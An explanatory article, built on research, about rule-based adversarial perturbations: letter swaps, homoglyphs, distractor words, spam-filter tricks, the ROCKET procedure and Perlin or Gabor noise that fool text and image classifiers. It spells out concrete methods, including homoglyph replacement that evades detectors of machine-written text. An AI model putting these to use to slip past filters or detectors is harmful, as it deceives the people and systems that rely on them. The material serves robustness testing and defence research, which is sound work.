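# Rule-based adversarial perturbations: how they work, what they cost, and where stronger attacks outdo them

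## What is a rule-based adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model err, even though a person would judge the correct answer to be the same. A rule-based perturbation follows a predefined rule, such as swapping two neighbouring letters, rotating an image or adding patterned noise to it, and uses no information from inside the model. Researchers use such rules to test how reliable text and image classifiers are, and spammers have long used them to get past mail filters. Other attacks calculate the change from the model's gradients or use a second trained model to choose it.

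*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a film review, "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", which a sentiment classifier labels positive. Swapping two letters, so that "beautiful" becomes "beuatiful", is enough to change the label to negative, and so is dropping the "o" from "downbeat". A human reader takes both altered versions as the same praise with a typing error.

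The formal definition needs a classifier f, an input x and its true label y. An altered input x′ is adversarial if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

D measures the distance between the two inputs, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. For images, the budget is often a cap on how much any single pixel may change. For text, it may be a cap on the number of letters or the share of words edited; in the film review, D counts letter swaps and ε is one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives this definition and the assumption behind it, that small changes under D don't change the input's true class. Most evaluations also start only from inputs that the model classifies correctly. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

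In text, even a small edit can change the meaning. Substituting one letter turns "the plot is now convincing" into "the plot is not convincing", and a classifier that changes its label in response has made no mistake. An altered input therefore has to be valid, which means that people still read the original meaning in it and would still give it the original label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a paper on attacks against language models that act as classifiers, counts a sentence as adversarial only if it keeps its meaning and the model misclassifies it.

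### What the attacker can learn from the model

Attacks can be roughly ranked by how much the attacker must know about the model. At the lowest level, the attacker knows nothing about the model and cannot test inputs on it. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a malware author who cannot run the victim's detector before sending the program. A fixed rule works under these conditions because it requires no information from the model. Real attackers seem to succeed with rules fairly often. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers behind those examples had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimization.

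An attacker with slightly more access can send queries, each of which runs the attacked model on one input. In a decision-based attack, a query returns only the model's final label, such as "negative". *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) gives its attacker only these labels and 50 sample texts. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced the best-known early example for images, the Boundary Attack, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It starts from an image so distorted that the model gets it wrong, then moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label remains wrong.

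A score-based attack can also use the model's confidence scores. If a typo leaves the label at "positive" but lowers the confidence from 99% to 60%, the attacker knows that the typo helped, whereas the label alone would have shown no effect.

Gradient-based attacks need the most access to the model, since they normally require its parameters. The loss measures how wrong the model is on an input, and it grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to an image holds one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker who has the gradient can shift every pixel at once in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative version, takes many small steps towards higher loss and returns the image to the allowed range after each step,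 for example by cutting back any pixel that has moved by more than ε. Despite its name, PGD climbs the loss when the loss is computed against the true label. Letters can't be changed by small fractions, so attacks on text use the gradient to estimate which of many possible swaps would raise the loss most.

In a transfer attack, the attacker calculates gradients on a substitute model and then tries the result on the target, perhaps without querying it beforehand. The attack needs no access to the target, but it is not rule-based because the change depends on gradients rather than a fixed recipe.

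In principle, more access can only help an attacker, who can ignore whatever isn't needed, but in practice attacks that use more access are sometimes weaker. Suya and colleagues built the strongest attack so far for a setting in which the model returns scores for only its few most likely labels, and it still did worse than existing attacks that use only the top label. The order describes how much access an attacker has, and it is a poor guide to the strength of any particular attack.

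Learned attacks, in which a trained model writes or selects the changes, can fall anywhere in this order. Suya and colleagues list image generators, which are networks trained to turn an image into an adversarial version of it, among the transfer attacks. Brendel and colleagues class generators of the same general type as score-based attacks. For text, BERT-ATTACK uses a language model to propose substitute words that suit the context. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, and criticizes older methods for drawing their candidates from general heuristics without optimizing them against the specific model being attacked. *From Insight to Exploit* uses several large language models together to alter the text.

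### The rule and the search

A recipe such as "swap two neighbouring letters" leaves open which letters. Something has to choose among the possible swaps, and this choice is separate from the rule. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, a software toolkit for attacks on language models, make the separation explicit by building every attack out of four parts:

- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded, for instance whether the label has changed.
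- The constraints throw out alterations that go too far, such as those that touch too many words or break the grammar.
- The transformation takes a text and returns a list of altered versions. This is where a rule belongs.
- The search method queries the model and picks its way through the altered versions.

The parts are interchangeable, as a handful of the toolkit's 16 original attacks shows.

| Attack | Transformation | Search | Feedback from the model |
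|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | Letter swaps, drops, insertions and keyboard slips | Greedy | Labels; scores from the second edit on |
| DeepWordBug | Letter swaps, drops, insertions and substitutions | Greedy, most important words first | Scores |
| TextFooler | Replacement by a word of similar meaning | Greedy, most important words first | Scores |
| Alzantot and colleagues | Replacement by a word of similar meaning | Genetic algorithm | Scores |
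| BERT-ATTACK | Replacement proposed by a language model | Greedy, most important words first | Scores |
| HotFlip | Word swap chosen by gradient | Beam search | Gradients |

TextFooler shares its transformation with the attack by Alzantot and colleagues and its search with DeepWordBug, while those two attacks differ from each other in both. A greedy search settles on the best single edit before looking for the next one. To find the important words, an attacker typically removes or masks each word in turn and measures how far the model's confidence falls.

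The letter swap in the film review illustrates the distinction. Pruthi and colleagues allow swaps only among a word's interior letters, and they exclude very common words and words of fewer than four letters. Five words in the review qualify, with 27 possible swaps in total.

Someone may apply the rule by picking one of the 27 at random and sending the result, which takes no queries. Morris and colleagues offer this method, which uses a transformation and constraints but no search, as a tool for enlarging training data.

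An attacker may also retry the rule until the model's answer changes. For single edits, Pruthi and colleagues try the permitted changes one by one and stop at the first that flips the label. With swaps alone, this would take at most 27 queries for the review.

Alternatively, the attacker may use the model's confidence scores to choose which edits to try. If no single swap works, Pruthi and colleagues keep the one that left the model least confident and then try every permitted edit on the remaining words. For the review, this takes about 50 queries. Without the scores, an exhaustive search would have to cover 289 pairs of swaps in different words.

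Blind application and retrying both count as rule-based, because the attacker settles the list of candidate changes before the first query and uses the model's answers, if at all, only to decide when to stop. Steering by scores makes the attack score-based, even with the same kind of typos, because the model's output then determines which candidates the attacker tries next. The border is not perfectly sharp, since retrying does use the model's decisions. Brendel and colleagues accept a comparable procedure for images, moving further in one random direction until the label changes, as a naive decision-based attack. Usage also varies a little in the literature, but *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) draws much the same line, dividing attacks into rule-based, score-based and gradient-based ones.

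Keeping the parts separate matters when comparing attacks. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing attacks as published, because their constraints differ. An attack may have a higher success rate because its transformation or search is better, or equally because its looser constraints allow alterations that another attack would have rejected.

### Success, cost and accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker causes the model to make an error. The effort an attack takes is usually measured in queries to the model per input. The blind rule uses none, while NIST reports that recent query-based attacks typically use fewer than 1,000.

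From the model's side there are two accuracies to report, and they can lie far apart. Worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model is right for every variant tried. Pruthi and colleagues write it as the average, over all sentences s, of

min 1[C(s′) = y], taken over all s′ in A(s),

where C is the classifier, A(s) is the set of altered versions, and the bracket is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A single error among the variants brings the minimum to 0. Average-case accuracy replaces the minimum by the mean, so it is the share of variants that the model gets right, averaged over inputs. Suppose that two reviews have 27 variants each, and that the model errs on just one of the 54. Its average-case accuracy is 98% and its worst-case accuracy 50%.

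Worst-case accuracy can be calculated from a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs and the attack's success rate. If a model classifies 90% of unaltered inputs correctly and an attack succeeds on half of those, worst-case accuracy is 45%. That figure is an upper bound, since a more thorough search might find more errors. Carlini and colleagues note that the true worst case is usually impossible to compute, while a few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate an average. They also show why the average cannot replace the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail, but an attacker can search for the failure deliberately instead of relying on chance.

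### Origins in spam

The practice is older than research on attacking neural networks. Spammers broke up or respelled telltale words, and Computerworld's *Uh-oh* gives "V1agra" and "V i a g r a" as examples that most recipients can read and a simple word filter may miss. The programmer John Graham-Cumming presented a collection of such tricks at the 2003 MIT Spam Conference. Devers (2003), in *2003 MIT Spam Conference*, describes one in which the sender put each column of letters into its own HTML column, so that the message looked normal on screen but was gibberish to most filters. Spammers also added innocent words to outweigh the suspicious ones. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested two versions of that rule on a short spam message. When they added 100 random dictionary words, the filter SpamBayes accepted none of 1,000 copies as legitimate, though it classed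 most as unsure; when they added 100 common English words, it accepted 943. Another filter, CRM114, caught every copy in both tests. Graham-Cumming went further at the 2004 conference. According to Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), which cites a BBC report, he sent himself the same message 10,000 times with random words added, and trained a second, "evil" filter on the copies that got through. It found words such as "Berkshire" and "wireless", any one of which could get a message past his real filter. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, blamed the naivety of such filters, which accept an innocent word wherever it appears. His experiment started with a rule that added words blindly and became an attack that learned from the filter's decisions alone, nine years before researchers published the first gradient-based attacks on neural networks.

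## How do fixed rules alter text so that a classifier errs?

Rules for text change characters, words or whole sentences. Many come directly from the spammers' respellings and added words, while others need a dictionary or a phonetic code. *TextFlint* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a toolkit for testing language software, offers 20 general rules and 60 for particular tasks, none of which requires querying the attacked model.

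### Rules for characters, words and sentences

Chen and colleagues illustrate the main rules in their toolkit, RobTest, with the sentence "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy." The table uses that sentence and adds examples for a few rules that they describe but don't illustrate.

| Unit | Rule | Example | Outside resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Delete a letter | "swet" for "sweet" | None |
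| Character | Insert a letter | "smaurt" for "smart" | None |
| Character | Swap two neighbouring letters | "adn" for "and" | None |
| Character | Substitute a letter | "playfil" for "playful" | None, or a keyboard layout |
| Character | Repeat a letter | "comeddy" for "comedy" | None |
| Character | Use look-alikes | "ŝmârt" for "smart" | A list of similar-looking characters |
| Character | Use a sound-alike | "wotch" for "watch" | A phonetic code and a collection of spellings |
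| Word | Use a synonym | "naughty" for "playful" | A dictionary of synonyms |
| Word | Change the inflection | "watched" for "watch" | A tool that recognizes parts of speech, and a table of word forms |
| Sentence | Append something irrelevant | "True is not False." | None, or word counts from labelled texts |

Random letter edits need no outside information, but a rule that imitates real typing needs something like a keyboard layout or a list of misspellings. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, replace letters only with their neighbours on the keyboard, so "d" can become "e", "s", "x", "c", "f" or "r". *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, changes only words listed in a hand-made dictionary of common misspellings. One rule by Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, disturbs a word more thoroughly by shuffling all the letters between the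 first and the last.

Eger, Şahin and colleagues introduced VIPER in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019). It replaces each character with a look-alike at a fixed probability. One version finds look-alikes through the official Unicode descriptions of characters. The description of "â", for example, names a small "a" with an accent. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) uses this version with a probability of 0.1 to keep the text readable and 0.4 to make the attack more likely to succeed. Readers can see an added accent, but they can hardly see a homoglyph, which is a character that looks the same as another but has a different code, such as the Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a". Because *RAID* uses only homoglyphs that an untrained eye can't detect, it can replace every character that has one.

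*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) draws sound-alike substitutes from spellings collected from over 18 million sentences by internet users. A spelling can replace a word if it is within a set number of letter edits and shares the word's code under a modified version of Soundex, a scheme that gives similar-sounding words the same code. With a limit of two edits, for example, "dirrrty" can replace "dirty".

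Synonyms come from reference works such as WordNet, an English dictionary that groups words by meaning. A dictionary may list "naughty" as a synonym for "playful", although replacing "playful" with "naughty" would change how a reader takes the review. Changes of inflection usually stay closer to the original meaning. In *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) try the possible forms of each noun, verb and adjective and keep the one that most increases the model's loss. Their attack is more than a fixed rule because it uses the model's loss to choose the forms, but choosing them at random would be rule-based. RobTest also includes paraphrases and substitutes proposed by a language model, but those are learned attacks.

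Some rules exploit the structure of one task. Suppose a classifier has to judge only the burgers in "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries". One of Wang and colleagues' rules turns this into "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries", which doesn't change the review's opinion of the burgers. Applying the rule requires knowing which words describe which dish. Altering restaurant reviews in this way reduced the accuracy of BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt into a classifier, from 90.6% to 52.5%.

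Very crude rules can also work. *On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* describes earlier work by Gröndahl and colleagues, who removed all the spaces from a text, added the word "love", or did both, which worked best.

### Why one wrong letter matters

The exact type of typo seems to matter little. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024) compared insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps on detectors of machine-written text and found similar trends for all four. All four turn a familiar word into a string that is rare or absent in the model's training data.

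Most language models process text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, rather than letter by letter. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the model looks up an embedding for each one, a list of numbers learned in training. Common words usually have their own token, and the tokenizer splits anything else into shorter pieces called subwords.

Kumar and colleagues give an example from BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, in a film review that ends with "human nature". The word "nature" is a single token. A slip on the keyboard makes it "natuee", which isn't in the vocabulary. WordPiece then takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word and repeats this with whatever remains:

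1. It finds no entry for "natuee", "natue" or "natu", but it does find "nat", which becomes the first token.
2. The letters "uee" remain. No entry matches all three, but one matches "ue".
3. The last letter, "e", has its own entry.

The model therefore receives "nat", "##ue" and "##e", where the two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. None of the three embeddings has much to do with nature. In the same sentence "rather" became "rathee", which WordPiece cut into "rat" and "##hee".

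WordPiece splits even the correctly spelled "communicates" into "communicate" and "##s", but the model can recover the meaning from those pieces. A typo makes the splits fall in places unrelated to meaning. Newer tokenizers also split misspelled words this way. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "development" is one token, but swapping two letters splits it into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment", and inserting an "f" splits it into "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment".

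Even a low rate of typos affects many words. If each letter has a 5% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵). Kumar and colleagues tested BERT on film reviews using the F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The score fell from 0.93 on clean text to 0.79 with 5% of characters replaced, 0.62 with 10% and 0.51 with 15%, even though they had trained the model on reviews with the same rate of typos.

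Yang and Gao found in 2019 that misspellings hurt BERT more than adding or removing whole words, according to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025). *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) traces this difference to the tokenizer. Across five families of tokenizers, at a noise rate of 10%, one changed letter altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one deleted word altered 1.0 to 1.7. The paper also tests how well nine models that represent sentences as vectors judge the similarity of two sentences. The models kept 51–63% of their original performance when 10% of characters were replaced and 87–89% when 10% of words were deleted. This comparison exaggerates the effect of a single typo relative to a single missing word, because changing 10% of letters damages about 41% of five-letter words.

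A more direct test compared four models that Tao and colleagues had trained with the same recipe. With 10% of characters replaced, the model that takes single characters as input, and so has no words to split, kept 70% of its performance, while the three with subword tokenizers kept 49–55%. Tokenization seems to explain a good part of the damage, though the character-level model still lost 30%. An edit's effect also depends on more than the number of tokens it changes. When a letter edit and a word edit changed the same number of tokens, the word edit moved the sentence's vector about three times as far.

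Large language models can also repair some of the splitting. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) shows that they rebuild words internally when the tokenizer splits them into single characters. That experiment used correctly spelled words, though, whereas a typo also changes the letters. In *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep whole words together tended to be more vulnerable than those that use small pieces throughout, because a typo changes the split less when the pieces are small.

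An appended sentence leaves every original token intact, so it must cause errors in some other way. The model may have learned to associate certain words with certain answers. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) added empty phrases to questions for a question-answering model. Phrases built around words that strongly influenced the model, such as "not" and "same", together lowered its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Phrases made of words with little influence lowered it only to 27.1%. Finding the influential words required access to the model's internals, and a fixed rule written without that access would probably reduce accuracy by an amount between these two.

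Newer models that reason before they answer can be distracted too. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) adds a sentence to simple arithmetic problems, such as one about the probable weights of the animals in a problem about a cat and a dog. The model gave the added words much more attention (the weight it places on each token while producing its answer) when it answered wrongly. This correlation is consistent with the distractor misleading the model, but it can't show that the attention caused the error.

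### The ROCKET procedure

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, combined a distractor with random letter edits in a procedure they call ROCKET. They wanted to imitate real attackers, who can see only whether a filter accepts a message. Their rules come from actual evasions on social media, the experience of practitioners, competition reports and research papers, and they kept only those that are easy to apply without outside knowledge. The procedure runs as follows:

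1. **Add a distractor.** Count the words in some sample texts and choose one that is more common under the label the attacker wants. For news articles this is "Reuters", with five copies before the text and 30 after it.
2. **List the content words.** Leave out stop words such as "the" and "of". The distractor itself stays as it is, and only words from the original text are open to editing.
3. **Sample a batch.** Draw between three and eight words from the list, depending on the task.
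4. **Apply random character rules.** For each word in the batch, choose one of five rules: insert a space, insert an irrelevant character, delete a character, swap two neighbours or substitute one character. "Foolish" may become "foo lish", "foo^lish", "foolih", "fooilsh" or "foo1ish".
5. **Query the model.** Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise try new random edits until the batch reaches its limit, take its words off the list and return to step 3.

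The attack fails if it runs out of words or reaches the overall limit, which ranges from 30 to 180 modifications depending on the task.

ROCKET is a decision-based attack that queries the model, and its average ranged from 18.5 to 324 queries per text across the ten datasets in the paper. It still counts as rule-based because the model's outputs determine only when the attack stops.

The distractor can be far longer than the message. For toxic comments, Chen and colleagues append "peace" 180 times, and the tweets in one of their datasets average 14 words. With spaces, the 180 copies add 1,080 characters. The average edit distance between original and altered tweets was 1,083, which leaves only three or four characters for the letter edits. Chen and colleagues don't test the distractor and the letter edits separately, so their results don't show how much each contributes to the attack's success.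 They accept such conspicuous changes, which a tight perturbation budget would rule out, because a real attacker cares mainly that the message gets through and stays readable.

### The size of the search space

ROCKET samples at random because no attacker could try every combination. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give the number of altered texts for an attack that replaces words. With W words and T possible substitutes for each, it is

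(T + 1)^W − 1.

Each word can stay as it is or be replaced by one of T substitutes, so a text of n words has (T + 1)ⁿ − 1 altered versions, with the 1 subtracted to exclude the original. A 20-word sentence with ten substitutes per word has 11²⁰ − 1 altered versions, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰. Trying them all at a million queries per second would take some 21 million years.

A perturbation budget greatly reduces this number. If the attacker may change at most two of the 20 words, there are 200 ways to change one word and 19,000 ways to change two (190 pairs with 100 combinations each), for a total of 19,200.

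The number of attempts a random rule needs depends on how common errors are. If one variant in 50 fools the model, random draws will need 50 attempts on average, however many variants exist. When errors are very rare, the attacker needs guidance, such as greedy search with importance ranking. For the 20-word sentence, this takes about 220 queries at most, 20 to rank the words and 200 to try their substitutes. But it tries only a tiny fraction of the variants and can miss combinations that would have worked.

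### What happens when a single rule gets stronger

An attacker can also intensify a rule by applying it to more of the text. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested this with homoglyphs on a detector of machine-written text. The detector is based on RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, and scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). A machine-written text evades it by scoring below 0.5.

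| Characters replaced | Average swaps per text | Texts that evaded the detector | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

Going from 5% to 10% more than doubled the evasion rate, but going from 15% to 30% raised it by only one percentage point while almost doubling the number of swaps.

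From the 5% rate onwards, the average score almost equals the share of texts that the detector still caught, for instance 0.59 and 59% at the 20% rate. This hints that nearly every text scored close to either 0 or 1. If so, the texts still caught were not moving gradually towards the threshold, and further swaps would have little chance of pushing them across it.

Creanga and Dinu attribute the successful evasions to the tokenizer, since homoglyphs turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones. RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes and can encode any character, so rare tokens are more likely than unknown ones. This would also explain some of the levelling off, because as the rate rises, more swaps fall on words that an earlier swap has already broken. But it can't explain all of it, because the share of five-letter words with at least one swap, calculated as for typos, still rises from 67% to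 83% between the 20% and 30% rates, while evasion stays at 41%.

This detector's tendency to answer "machine" may also partly explain why it still caught 59% of the texts despite the homoglyphs. It gave that label to 76.3% of academic abstracts written by people.

Other detectors have no such ceiling. In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, whose method Creanga and Dinu followed, Wolff and Wolff (2020) also attacked a detector based on RoBERTa that initially caught 97.44% of machine-written texts. Replacing 1.5% of the characters, all of them an "a" or an "e", cut this to 13.57%, and replacing every "a" and "e" cut it to 0.26%. The choice of letters also mattered, since the detector still caught 42.25% after the same number of swaps on the letter "p".

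Applying a rule more heavily can even help the detector. In *SilverSpeak*, Creo and Pudasaini (2024) replaced characters with homoglyphs and tested seven detectors on the results. At low replacement rates, all seven tended to mistake machine-written texts for human ones. At higher rates, two of them, DetectGPT and Ghostbuster, labelled nearly everything as machine-written. On news articles, DetectGPT's labels had a correlation of 0.34 with the true labels when 15% of characters were replaced, compared with 0.23 when none were. Replacing only 5% would have worked better for an attacker trying to pass machine-written text off as human.

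A plateau therefore describes one rule against one model, and doesn't show that the model resists other rules. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) found that BERT's accuracy on film reviews kept falling throughout the range of random typos they tested, from 86.1% with one typo to 60.8% with five and 39.3% with ten. When they used gradients to choose the words, accuracy fell faster at first but settled at 53.0%. Once a rule has reached its plateau, changing the rule or the choice of letters is likely to reveal more than raising the rate.

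A defence against one rule may not work against another. A standard Unicode clean-up called NFKC made no difference to Creanga and Dinu's attack, but a table that turns common look-alikes back into Latin letters cut its success rate from 41% to 2%. The table can't correct ordinary misspellings, because they contain only Latin letters. In Wolff and Wolff's experiments, misspelling 5% of the words reduced the share of machine-written texts that the detector caught from 97.44% to 22.68%.

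## How do fixed rules generate noise that fools image classifiers?

A rule for images can change the entire input slightly, whereas a rule for text has to replace whole characters. A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, usually between 0 and 255. Some rules move the pixels, for example by rotating the image, but noise rules leave them in place and add a small positive or negative amount to each number, whose size never exceeds the budget ε.

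### Random signs

The simplest noise rule is to toss a coin for every number in the image, adding ε for heads and subtracting it for tails. Every number then changes by ε, the most the budget allows. *Foolbox* (2017), a toolkit for testing how robust models are, includes similar attacks with other kinds of random noise and searches for the smallest amount of noise that changes the label.

Random signs do little damage. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) tested them on Inception v3, a convolutional network (a model that slides small filters over an image to detect local patterns). The network misclassified 22.3% of the unaltered photographs, and the median random pattern with ε = 16 raised this to 27.0%. All 10,000 patterns gave error rates between 26.0% and 27.9%, so the choice of pattern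 hardly mattered. An image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, so a random pattern almost never lines up with the changes to which the network is most sensitive.

A single pattern can fool a classifier on many images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) used access to a model to compute one that fooled it on 85% of images, far more than random noise of similar size. Such patterns have visible stripes and swirls. Co and colleagues noticed that they resemble procedural noise, the natural-looking textures that short formulas generate in computer graphics, and tried the formulas as attacks.

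### Building Perlin noise

Ken Perlin developed the best-known of these formulas for films in the 1980s. The version that Co and colleagues use works as follows:

1. Lay a square lattice over the image and give each lattice point an arrow of length 1 in a pseudo-random direction. Graphics programmers call the arrow a gradient, but it has nothing to do with a model's loss.
2. For each pixel, find the four surrounding lattice points and take the dot product of each point's arrow with the pixel's offset from that point. If the pixel lies 0.25 to the right of a point and 0.5 above it, and the arrow points right, the result is 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.25.
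3. Blend the four results into one value, p(x, y). The weights come from s(t) = 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, where t runs from 0 to 1 between neighbouring lattice points. A pixel a quarter of the way across gives the far side a weight of about 0.10. The curve is flat at both ends, so no seams appear along the lattice lines.
4. Add finer copies of the pattern, called octaves, each with twice the frequency of the one before: S(x, y) = Σ p(2ⁿ⁻¹x/λx, 2ⁿ⁻¹y/λy), for n from 1 to Ω.
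5. Pass the sum through a sine, G(x, y) = sin(2πφ · S(x, y)). The gentle slopes become bands, because G goes through a full cycle each time S rises by 1/φ.
6. Fit the result to the budget, add it to the image and cut off any values outside the range from 0 to 255.

Four parameters control the pattern. The wavelengths λx and λy set the width and height of the lattice squares, φ sets how closely the bands follow one another, and Ω is the number of octaves, from one to four. Co and colleagues add the octaves at equal strength, but designers often make each finer octave fainter, as *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) does to imitate fog in satellite and aerial images.

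### Building Gabor noise

Gabor noise starts from a small patch of parallel stripes that fade with distance from its centre. The formula for this patch, the Gabor kernel, is

g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos[(2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω)].

The cosine produces stripes with spacing λ and direction ω, and the exponential makes them fade at a rate that depends on σ. To fill the image, the rule centres copies of the kernel on random points and adds the copies together. A fourth parameter, ξ, is the number of stripe directions. With ξ = 1 all the stripes run the same way, and with ξ = 12 the texture looks much the same in every direction. Co and colleagues also even out the contrast so that no part of the pattern is faint.

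An input to Inception v3 has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers. With either texture, an attacker has only four to choose.

### How much error the patterns cause

Co and colleagues generated 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns with random parameters. They added each pattern, with ε = 16, to the same 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of images sorted into 1,000 categories. The table gives the share of the photographs that Inception v3 then misclassified.

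| Pattern | Random signs | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| 25th percentile | 26.8% | 39.9% | 47.2% |
| Median | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| 75th percentile | 27.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| Strongest | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

These rates include the 22.3% of photographs that the network gets wrong without any noise. The median Perlin pattern therefore adds 35.4 percentage points of error, and the median random pattern adds 4.7. Perlin noise adds over seven times as much error as random signs, although its raw error rate is only about twice as high. These are net increases, since noise occasionally corrects a wrong label. The median Perlin pattern must have made the network mislabel at least 46% of the photographs it first classified correctly.

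A companion study, *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019), avoids the problem by counting changed predictions, which makes the rate zero for unaltered images. With a smaller budget of ε = 12, the median Gabor pattern changed 34.9% of Inception v3's predictions, and random signs changed 13.2%. On VGG-19, an older network, the figures were 55.5% and 21.0%.

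All of these attacks add one pattern blindly to every image. The error rates in the next table come from a different test. Co and colleagues tried all 1,000 Perlin patterns, all 1,000 Gabor patterns or 10,000 patterns of random signs on each image, and counted an error if any one of them worked. The last column leaves out images that the network misclassified before any pattern was added, on the assumption that the Perlin column counts all of them as errors.

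| Network | No noise | Random signs | Gabor | Perlin | Perlin, initially correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 57.1% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 55.7% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 46.8% | 89.2% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 38.7% | 81.1% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 37.5% | 72.7% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

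For Inception v3, the corrected figure is close to the 91.6% that Co and colleagues report elsewhere for initially correct images. With the same correction, the rate for random signs is only 31.5%, down from 46.8%, even though that attack had ten times as many patterns available.

The network in the last row was trained on adversarial images from gradient-based attacks. This training helped somewhat, but Perlin noise still fooled the network on about three quarters of the images it had classified correctly.

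A pattern that works on one network tends to work on others. The Perlin pattern that was strongest on Inception v3 caused 73.2% error there, 86.7% on VGG-19 and 45.9% on the adversarially trained network. Images differ much more in how easily noise affects them. In the 2019 Gabor study, a quarter of the images kept their label on Inception v3 under almost every pattern, while another quarter changed label under at least 65.6% of the patterns.

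### Why textures work better than random signs

Co and colleagues suggest that procedural noise resembles the simple features, such as edges and stripes, that the first layers of a convolutional network detect. The filters that networks learn from photographs often look like Gabor kernels. Later layers build on the output of these filters, so a pattern that activates them across the whole image could disrupt the network whatever the image contains.

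Some of the evidence comes from *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017), which computed patterns from the network itself. It used gradients on just 64 images to look for the small pattern that would most change a chosen hidden layer's output. The patterns for early layers resembled both procedural noise and published pictures of what an edge-detecting layer responds to, and they tended to be the most effective. With ε = 10, a pattern from an early layer of VGG-19 changed 60% of predictions, while patterns from three later layers changed 33%, 50% and 52%. The effect doesn't fall steadily with depth, and the resemblance is only indirect evidence that these patterns and procedural noise work in the same way.

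Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) explain this mathematically in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so a sine wave passes through it with only its position and strength changed. A stack of such layers therefore scales each frequency by a fixed amount, and the small change with the largest effect is a wave at the frequency the stack amplifies most. The proof covers linear layers whose edges wrap around. Layers that shrink the image mix a few frequencies together. Real networks also have non-linear steps between layers, so the result is only a guide for them.

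The theory still seems to be a good guide. Tsuzuku and Sato added a single wave to every image, which changed around 40% of predictions with ε = 10 and 70% with ε = 20 on various convolutional networks. The attacker only has to choose the wave's frequency, and the model's labels are enough to do that. The theory would also explain why random signs are so weak. They spread their strength evenly over all frequencies, while Gabor stripes and Perlin bands concentrate it in a few.

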